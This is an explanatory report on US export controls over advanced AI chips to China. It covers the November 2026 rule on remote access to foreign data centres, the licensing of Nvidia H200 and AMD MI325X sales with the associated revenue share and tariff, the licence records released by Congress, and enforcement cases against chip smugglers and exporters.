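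On this evidence, the United States can use design software effectively as a short-term threat, but less so as a permanent control, because each use of this leverage encourages Chinese designers to adopt domestic tools and so weakens the next threat.

### Why renting chips was legal

A company that rents an AI processor sends data and instructions to a data centre and gets results back. The chip stays in the data centre and the customer learns nothing about how to make one, so the rental involves neither a shipment nor a release of technology.

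BIS adopted this reading in a January 2009 advisory opinion, concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS applied similar reasoning to software, finding that no export occurred if a company let foreign customers use a program on an American server but not download it.

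These opinions predate the AI boom, when few people worried about who rented computing time. They became a problem for the chip controls because a developer can train a model on rented processors and then download its parameters as a file. Megaspeed International, for example, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

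BIS restricted remote use of chips in a few cases before November 2026. In May 2025 it warned that sellers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The January 2026 policy on the H200 made safeguards on remote access a condition of case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie notes, but that policy concerns chips going to China and Macau. An ordinary Chinese AI company could still rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy without a licence.

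### How the November 2026 control works

The new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, regulates the chips in the data centre, not the rental contract. An exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Wiley therefore regards the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing but not completely reversing it. The news digest AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is slightly wrong to describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

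(The rule calls these chips "advanced SI semiconductors", using the official term "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI.)

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. The control also covers indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will pass the computing power on to a Chinese company.

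The threshold of 12 million TPP equals roughly 760 H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or 330 of the newer B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has about the same computing power as the H200, so training V3 on 760 H200s would take about five months. The threshold therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough computing power to train a model that was impressive in 2024, but not enough to compete with what the leading laboratories were training two years later.

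The rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", so operators can't stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the sites can be in different cities.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local customers and later starts supplying computing power to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a separate licence. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they took no part in the original sale. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the control by waiting until after delivery to sign the Chinese contract.

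Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future supplies, probably because running chips that are already installed involves no new export for BIS to punish. It is still serious for a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

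Officials review all these applications case by case, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia doesn't face a presumption of denial if it tries to rent H200s from someone else, even though it does if it tries to buy them.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers programs that choose which products, videos or posts to show each user. Chinese shopping and social media companies can rent as much computing capacity for these programs as they like.

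### An operator with two linked sites

Suppose a Japanese company has data centres in Tokyo and Osaka with 2,000 H200s each. It moves work between them when one is busy and keeps copies of its customers' data at both. One customer, an AI developer from Hangzhou, rents 450 chips at each site to train language models.

Each site supplies this customer with about 7.1 million TPP, which is well under the threshold. But the sites are linked, so the total is about 14.2 million and the control applies. What happens next depends on what the operator does:

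| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The contract began before 19 November 2026 | The operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| The operator reduces the customer to 375 chips at each site | About 11.9 million TPP, so no licence |
| The customer had 300 chips at each site and asks for 450 in March 2027 | The operator needs a licence before it agrees, although no chip moves |
| The customer uses all its chips to rank products in an online shop | No licence, because of the recommender exemption |
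| The operator runs the sites as separate businesses with no shared work or data | Each site stays below the threshold, so no licence |

A single Chinese contract can also interfere with the operator's entire supply of chips. Suppose the operator orders another 1,000 H200s for Osaka, all for Japanese customers. The licence requirement depends on what the data centre does, and does not seem to distinguish between the chips that serve the Chinese customer and the others. If Nvidia's distributor knows about the Hangzhou contract, it will probably want a licence for the whole order.

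The last row of the table shows that a determined customer could respond by renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. This would work well for answering users' questions (inference), because each site can do that independently, but poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between the chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese laboratories may do more of their training inside China and use foreign data centres for inference, as these incentives would suggest.

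### Objections to the rule

The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies used remotely before the rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", pointing out that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad for a company with a Chinese parent. The dispute could depend on the meaning of "for". If an operator bought chips to fulfil a contract with a Chinese tenant, BIS could say that the chips were for the tenant from the start.

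Operators can reply that BIS told the industry twice that cloud computing was outside its rules, and that they invested on that basis. The new rule also gives them a good argument, because BIS would hardly have needed § 744.24 if the old requirement already covered these data centres. But the 2009 and 2014 opinions dealt with selling computing time, and did not promise that anyone could buy chips on a Chinese company's behalf. BIS's position is probably strongest where a Chinese company chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and was the only user. It is much weaker against a normal cloud provider that happened to have Chinese customers.

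A more practical complaint is the burden on operators. A cloud company may have thousands of customers, some of which resell capacity, and ownership can change during a contract. The company now has to trace its customers' parent companies and keep a running total for the Chinese ones across all its linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting publicly on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS answers that the checks are part of complying with the control, and said in its press release that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. That seems reasonable for large contracts, since few customers rent 760 advanced chips and an operator should know who they are. Resellers are harder to check, because a Chinese company could spread its orders among many of them.

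The recommender exemption, by contrast, may be too generous. BIS's reason, that these systems do not pose the same threat, is fair for an online shop. But chips that recommend videos can also train a language model, and an operator often can't see what its customers are running, especially if they encrypt their data. The companies with the largest recommender systems, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, are also among China's leading AI developers. The exemption would be safer if BIS required operators to measure how customers use the chips, since training a large language model, unlike serving recommendations, tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. This would be imperfect, because companies also have to train their recommender systems.

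The rule originated outside the Commerce Department, which apparently did not want it. This may affect how strictly BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the licensing system, applies the rule. McGuire, the former official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on chip exports for months.

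### Early effects on the cloud business

Companies went further than the text required. Within a week, some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A neocloud with one small Chinese customer is far below 12 million TPP. But a seller can't easily check that figure, and it loses little by refusing the order while other customers are waiting for the same chips.

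The reaction was sharpest in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

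AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule. Nanos and colleagues give a similar figure, at least $11 billion for 2026, but they take it from public trade statistics, so it measures hardware shipments rather than lost cloud contracts.

The $12.58 billion is the more relevant figure, but it is early and rough. It combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones, and some of the delayed business may resume once operators get licences or drop their Chinese customers. It also can't all be due to § 744.24, because the same rule introduced a separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. That requirement would have delayed many of these projects even if they had no Chinese tenants.

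Chinese companies still have at least one large legal option. Nanos and colleagues point out that they can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips delivered to a site within the United States. Closing this gap would probably take a law that lets BIS regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had not become law as of early December 2026.

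## Licensing decisions for Nvidia, AMD and their Chinese customers

A Chinese company needs the seller to obtain an export licence if it wants to install American AI chips in its own data centre rather than rent them abroad. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of even Nvidia's less powerful H20. By May 2026 BIS had approved licences for 879,868 far more powerful chips. Many fewer seem to have reached Chinese data centres, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips.

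### How an application travels

The exporter files an electronic application that gives the type of chip, quantity, value and intended use, and names the buyer, the end user and any intermediaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks the chip's classification and assesses each party's reliability, using any available intelligence reports. BIS's *Part 750* allows the departments of Defense, State and Energy to review any application. AI chips mainly concern Defense and State because both concentrate on items controlled for "regional stability", the legal ground for the chip controls.

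If the departments agree, BIS issues or refuses the licence. If they disagree, a department that loses can keep appealing, in the end to the President. The deadlines run from the day BIS registers the application:

| Stage | Who decides | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each reviewing department | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the departments | 53 |
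| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The President | 90, to file the appeal |

A department that gives no recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection. Only the head of a department can make the last two appeals, so few disputes are likely to reach them.

The licence review clock stops while BIS waits for more information, checks a buyer abroad or negotiates conditions with the applicant. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the review of its H200 licences took more than half a year, and these pauses may explain why.

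A licence covers only the parties, use, quantity and value written on it, and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as regular reports from the buyer, and the exporter has to tell each company which conditions apply to it. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice, or order a shipment to be turned back. If the applicant made a false statement or hid an important fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it.

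The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* requires BIS to keep licence applications, licences and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Applications contain customers' names, quantities and prices, which competitors would like to have. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can request the files, but can't publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. Before November 2026, outsiders therefore learned about chip licences mostly from company filings and leaks.

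### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

The new licence requirement cost Nvidia about a third of the roughly $7.1 billion in H20 sales it would otherwise have made in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The government reversed its position in July, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia would have owed about $1.1 billion on $7.1 billion of sales.

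Fortune (2025) reported that Trump called the H20 "obsolete". He described the payment as a price for permission, saying he had told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something".

Lawyers soon pointed to two obstacles. ECRA, the 2018 law behind the export rules, forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. The Constitution's Export Clause also bans taxes on goods exported from any state. Tom's Hardware cited a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court sided with an exporter against a harbour tax of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value. Trump's share was 15 per cent and also depended on the value of the goods.

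The government had a partial answer on each point. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention the payment, which made it harder to call the payment a licence fee but also left it unclear what would have obliged Nvidia to pay. On the Export Clause, the government could argue that H20s travel from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. Dong (2026), a lawyer at an advocacy group, acknowledges in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts may limit the clause to goods that leave the United States.

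Democratic members of Congress Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025) asked the administration in September to reverse the arrangement. By then the Chinese authorities had raised doubts about the H20. The 15 per cent share became less important than the deal that followed.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. The announcement followed a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

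On 19 December, before BIS had written a policy, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Three days later, two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask about Trump's decision to allow Nvidia AI chip sales to China, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

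The appeals process allows agencies such as the Pentagon to challenge a licence that the Commerce Department wants to grant. In this case the final appeal would have gone to the president, who had already announced the sales.

### The conditions of January 2026

BIS published its case-by-case policy on 15 January. Besides the ceilings on computing power and memory bandwidth, it sets nine requirements for applications, mostly about American supply, volume, testing and the customer.

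The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. Read strictly, this requirement is hard to meet. Dong notes that TSMC makes the H200 on the same processes as Nvidia's newest chips and has little capacity to spare. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, also expected the worldwide DRAM shortage to limit the number of licences. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", and BIS evidently accepted the certifications for a large number of chips.

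Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS's introduction describes this as a limit on shipments, but the regulation limits total computing power. For a single model the two limits are equivalent, because every chip has the same total processing performance. The US total covers shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application, so years of H200 sales count towards Nvidia's allowance, even though American customers have largely moved on to newer chips.

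An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment in the country before export, but may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. This would catch a mislabelled Blackwell chip, but would not show how the buyer will use a correctly labelled H200.

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List is involved. It must also describe how the buyer will secure the building and screen its users, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Much of this information comes from the buyer, so the exporter is partly vouching for what a Chinese company has told it.

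A licensed buyer that rents out computing power must not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and also publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS has not said publicly whether it reads the condition this way.

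When the policy came out, lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned about giving China more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

### The 25 per cent tariff

Trump turned his 25 per cent into an import tariff through a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). It took effect on the same day as BIS's policy and relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the President "adjust" imports that threaten national security.

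The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and government, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary considers good for the American supply chain. The tax therefore applies mainly to chips bound for other countries, such as H200s that stop in the United States for testing.

The two documents also block the usual ways to avoid duty on goods that only pass through the United States. American importers can often get a refund of duty, called drawback, when they re-export goods, but the proclamation forbids this. Companies can also hold foreign goods in special zones that count as outside the customs territory, then send them abroad without paying duty. But BIS requires the testing to take place inside the customs territory, which seems to rule out such zones.

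The new design gave the government a statute to rely on, which the 15 per cent share had lacked, but it raised other legal questions. The Congressional Research Service sets out three:

- Section 232 may not cover a tariff whose purpose is to charge for exports. The Supreme Court noted in February 2026 that the law authorises duties, but this one does not try to reduce imports that the government itself requires.
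- The tariff may still be a fee "in connection with" a licence, even though customs officers collect it instead of BIS. No court appears to have interpreted that phrase.
- The Export Clause may apply, because the chips now do leave from American soil. The 25 per cent tariff is weaker on this point than the 15 per cent share.

The government's best reply is that the tariff falls on imports. Nvidia would owe nothing on a chip it made in Arizona and sold to China, and the tariff might in theory apply to some chips imported for domestic use. Dong answers that the exemptions cover nearly every domestic use, and that courts look at how a tax works in practice rather than at its name. Dong's argument seems stronger, because Trump announced the percentage before the Commerce Secretary had finished the investigation that was supposed to justify it.

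The arrangement may never come before a judge. Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff, but the government could refuse their licences if they won a case. Dong thinks that others could sue, including rival chipmakers such as Huawei, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and American buyers who face higher prices. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that any of them would have the legal right to sue. In January two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement, but they asked only to see the company's records.

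### The records of 19 November 2026

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish BIS's figures. Its chair, the Republican Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that the release was the most detailed in ECRA's history. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, in 21 applications.

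EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown by buyer:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Named by the committee as a Chinese military company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, including Oriental Power Holdings | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance, including Beijing Zitiao | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Yes |
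| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000* | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Yes |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000* | – | Yes |

*EconoTimes implies the supplier but does not state it.

These rows total 572,000 chips. Press accounts do not name the intended recipients of the other 307,868. Some may have been for the online retailer JD.com, which TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) listed among about ten approved buyers in May.

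The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, so BIS probably limited each buyer to that many chips per supplier. Tencent and ByteDance each got 150,000 by ordering from both Nvidia and AMD, buying the AMD chips through subsidiaries. Tencent's 75,000 Nvidia chips were about a sixth of the 445,000 that Nvidia had requested for it.

BIS approved about one in four of the chips that exporters requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that this didn't look like approving everything "willy nilly". Meeks thought BIS had approved the licences "with little scrutiny". The ratio doesn't show how closely BIS examined the applications, because exporters may have requested more chips than they expected to get. The press accounts also don't show how many of the remaining 2.6 million chips were in applications that BIS had refused, cut down or not yet decided.

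The volume limit is a better test. AMD had approval to export at least 225,000 MI325Xs, or 300,000 if it was also Kuaishou's supplier. To export them all, it would need to have shipped at least twice as many of the same chip to customers in the United States, or 450,000 to 600,000 depending on whether it supplied Kuaishou. AMD does not publish unit sales, so outsiders can't tell whether it had shipped that many.

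BIS's tables mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". An approval lets the exporter sell up to a stated number of chips. It does not oblige anyone to buy them, and the Chinese authorities can still keep them out. The label also describes the position on 11 May, so it doesn't rule out later deliveries. Officials and reporters give a rough picture of those:

- In late February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
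- In mid-May there had still been no deliveries.
- In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. A unit of the telecoms company ZTE had just won approval as a buyer.
- By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters' sources.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

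Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that McGuire, the former official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. He referred to chips "sent to China", but the 31 per cent refers to approvals.

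According to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr, BIS approved licences for some of the companies before they were added to the list. Inquisitr does not name them, but Tencent can't be one of them, because the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025. The other three, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were not on the list at that time, so the companies added later must be among them. BIS can fairly defend those approvals by saying that the companies were not yet listed, but it can't say the same of Tencent, which had approval for more than half of the 272,000 chips.

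The main legal effect of the Pentagon's list is to keep the companies on it out of American defence contracts; it does not itself forbid exports. It can include firms that contribute to China's defence industry but sell mostly to civilians. BIS's policy bars sales to a "military end user", which the export rules define separately, so a company can be on the list and still qualify for H200s.

But the Pentagon also reviews licence applications and could have objected to these. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies take part in such decisions. Nobody has published the Pentagon's recommendations, so it is unclear whether its officials agreed, objected and were overruled, or let the 30-day review period pass without responding.

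### Doubts about the intermediaries

Nvidia often sells through distributors and server makers, and its license applications name them as well as the final users. The House committee named three that appear on several applications: Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. It said public reports had raised questions about the risk of diversion through them. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies".

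The public evidence comes mainly from a *New York Times* investigation, which found empty offices at both Maginfra and New Matrix and connections to firms under American sanctions. Mills (2026) summarises the findings on New Matrix in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Commerce approved H200 sales to New Matrix, although its office near Beijing appeared vacant and Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. Neither company answered CNBC's questions.

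A trading company needs little space if the servers it resells go straight to a customer's data centre, so an empty office does not prove smuggling. But BIS could have found the empty office by visiting before it issued a licence. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", which gave officials little help in deciding which buyers to check.

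### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia reported that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

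There are at least two plausible reasons. China was admitting few of the chips, so Nvidia may have had nowhere to send more. The political risk had also grown, with members of both parties calling for tougher rules on chips. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, so a company in Nvidia's position might prefer to stop before the government ordered it to.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If the quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed revenue covered all of them, Nvidia would have sold them for $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either the revenue excludes most of that stock, perhaps because the buyers had not yet taken ownership, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The May records imply that BIS had licensed at most about 655,000 Nvidia chips. Unless it approved many more later, the 600,000 would have used up almost all of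 Nvidia's licences.

The government's share is uncertain for the same reason. A quarter of $2.4 billion would be a tariff of $600 million, but the tariff depends on the value Nvidia declared when the chips entered the United States, which may have been lower than the final price.

### Should the United States license older chips?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese orders help pay for Nvidia's research and keep Chinese engineers dependent on its chips. Huang has said that broad controls cost American companies this income and push other countries to develop their own technology. Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to rework it for Huawei's, so each sale makes switching harder. Kessler was referring to this dependence when he said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". American companies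 meanwhile keep the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips for themselves and other customers.

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research is fairly weak. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. If Nvidia can give up those sales without explanation, its research budget does not depend on them.

The argument that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology is more serious, but it assumes that a Chinese company without H200s would buy Huawei processors instead, and that Huawei would grow stronger as a result. In 2026 Huawei could not get enough advanced dies and memory to meet demand. While that shortage lasts, Huawei can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so imported H200s mostly add to China's computing power and replace few Huawei processors. The argument will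 become stronger if Chinese factories catch up with demand. It also assumes that the Chinese government will let companies become dependent, which the government has mostly refused to do.

Opponents worry about the total computing power of the approved chips. The 879,868 chips are roughly equivalent to 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A single approval for 75,000 H200s covers about 100 times the amount that a Chinese company can rent from a foreign data centre without a licence under the November 2026 rule. With that many older chips, Chinese developers can still train strong models that both companies and the state can use.

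Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of the House, raised a separate objection to the payments, saying the 15 per cent deal signalled to China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". The charge might reduce sales a little by making the chips more expensive, but it also gives the government a financial reason to want more sales.

The case against large sales looks stronger than the case for them while China is short of chips. A small, monitored quantity would be easier to defend. The roughly 10,000 chips that each big buyer reportedly received are closer to that than the number BIS approved.

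### Bills to give Congress a say

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, the day Nvidia applied to supply Tencent. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing sales to American adversaries of chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). It is modelled on the law on arms sales, which gives Congress a short period to object. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 with support from both parties, and that the committee's version would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

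Under the arms-sales model, a sale goes ahead unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, which the President can veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. The Congressional Research Service describes the opposite rule in H.R. 6875, under which BIS generally could not license the chips for China unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval. Nvidia's request to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent would then have needed a majority in both the House and the Senate. With notification alone, opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop it.

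## How violations are found and punished

Licence conditions bind only the companies that apply for a licence. To stop everyone else, BIS depends on sellers to turn away suspicious buyers and on a small staff to find the shipments that sellers let through.

### From a suspicious order to a penalty

The seller makes the first check. BIS tells exporters to look for red flags and get an explanation before they ship. In May 2025 it published a list of red flags for AI chips. One is a buyer with no record of ordering such chips before the controls began in 2022. Another is a data centre that can't show it has enough electricity and cooling for the servers it wants. The seller earns money from the order, which weakens this check. Chips also pass through server makers and distributors, so the company that knows most about the final buyer may be several steps away from Nvidia.

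BIS officers also inspect sites abroad, either before the agency grants a licence or after the goods arrive. They make more than a thousand of these end-use checks a year, for all kinds of goods. In a data centre they can count the servers and compare serial numbers with the exporter's records. They need the host government's permission, and in China MOFCOM has to arrange the visit. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which means extra paperwork and no licence exceptions. After another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List.

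Customs records provide other leads. Exporters declare the contents, value and recipient of most large shipments from the United States, and analysts can look for odd patterns, such as a new trading company ordering thousands of servers. But exporters file no American declaration for a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if it needs an American licence. For those shipments, BIS relies on foreign customs data, banks' reports of suspicious payments, Nvidia's sales records, and tips from employees and competitors. Outsiders sometimes find violations first, as TechInsights did when it took apart Huawei's processor.

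BIS agents then investigate, often with the FBI. A minor case may end with a warning letter. For serious ones there are three main penalties:

- **Civil penalty.** BIS can demand about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to break the rules.
- **Denial order.** This bars a person or company from taking part in any export that American rules cover. BIS can impose a temporary one for 180 days while it investigates.
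- **Prosecution.** The Justice Department has to prove that the defendant broke the rules wilfully. The maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

The denial order is potentially the harshest of these penalties for a company. In 2018 one forced ZTE to stop most of its operations within weeks, and BIS lifted it three months later after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion. BIS would struggle to impose one on a large American chipmaker, because the order would also cut off the supply of chips to its customers.

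### BIS's staff and budget

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million the year before. The agency has roughly 600 staff, who also write the rules and process licences. The United States exports more than $2 trillion of goods a year, so BIS has less than 12 cents for every $1,000 of exports.

That ratio overstates the problem because most exports need no licence, but it also understates it because BIS has to police chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia alone sold more than $200 billion of products in its financial year to January 2026. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist noted that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region at the centre of most smuggling reports.

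### Four cases

In July 2025 Cadence, the design software company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied software and hardware worth about $45 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. Employees in China had dealt with the university under another name. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties and accepted three years of probation.

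Applied Materials paid more but avoided prosecution, settling with BIS in February 2026 for about $252 million over machines that implant charged atoms in silicon. The company had sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to SMIC without a licence in 2021 and 2022. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and BIS imposed the maximum penalty, twice their value. The settlement was larger than BIS's annual budget but equalled only about three days of the company's revenue. It came more than three years after the last shipment.

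Operation Gatekeeper concerned smaller traders. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a local businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and export offences. Hsu and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and prosecutors separately charged two other men. Trump cleared the H200 for export to China on the day of the announcement. Hsu had no licence, so the policy change didn't make his exports legal, but future defendants may use it to question how dangerous the chips were.

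The allegations in the largest server case of 2026 remain unproven. In March, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men connected to the company. The case involves Nvidia-based servers worth about $2.5 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Fortune*. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that the men used false documents and a pass-through company, and showed inspectors dummy servers. CFO Dive lists three conspiracy counts against each man: violating export law, smuggling, and defrauding the United States. One defendant was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).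 Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stresses that the company was not a defendant.

Official descriptions of the Supermicro case don't quite match. One FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" and another of billions of dollars' worth. An eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 of them. The larger figure may include everything the pass-through company ordered, and prosecutors would still have to show how much of it went to China.

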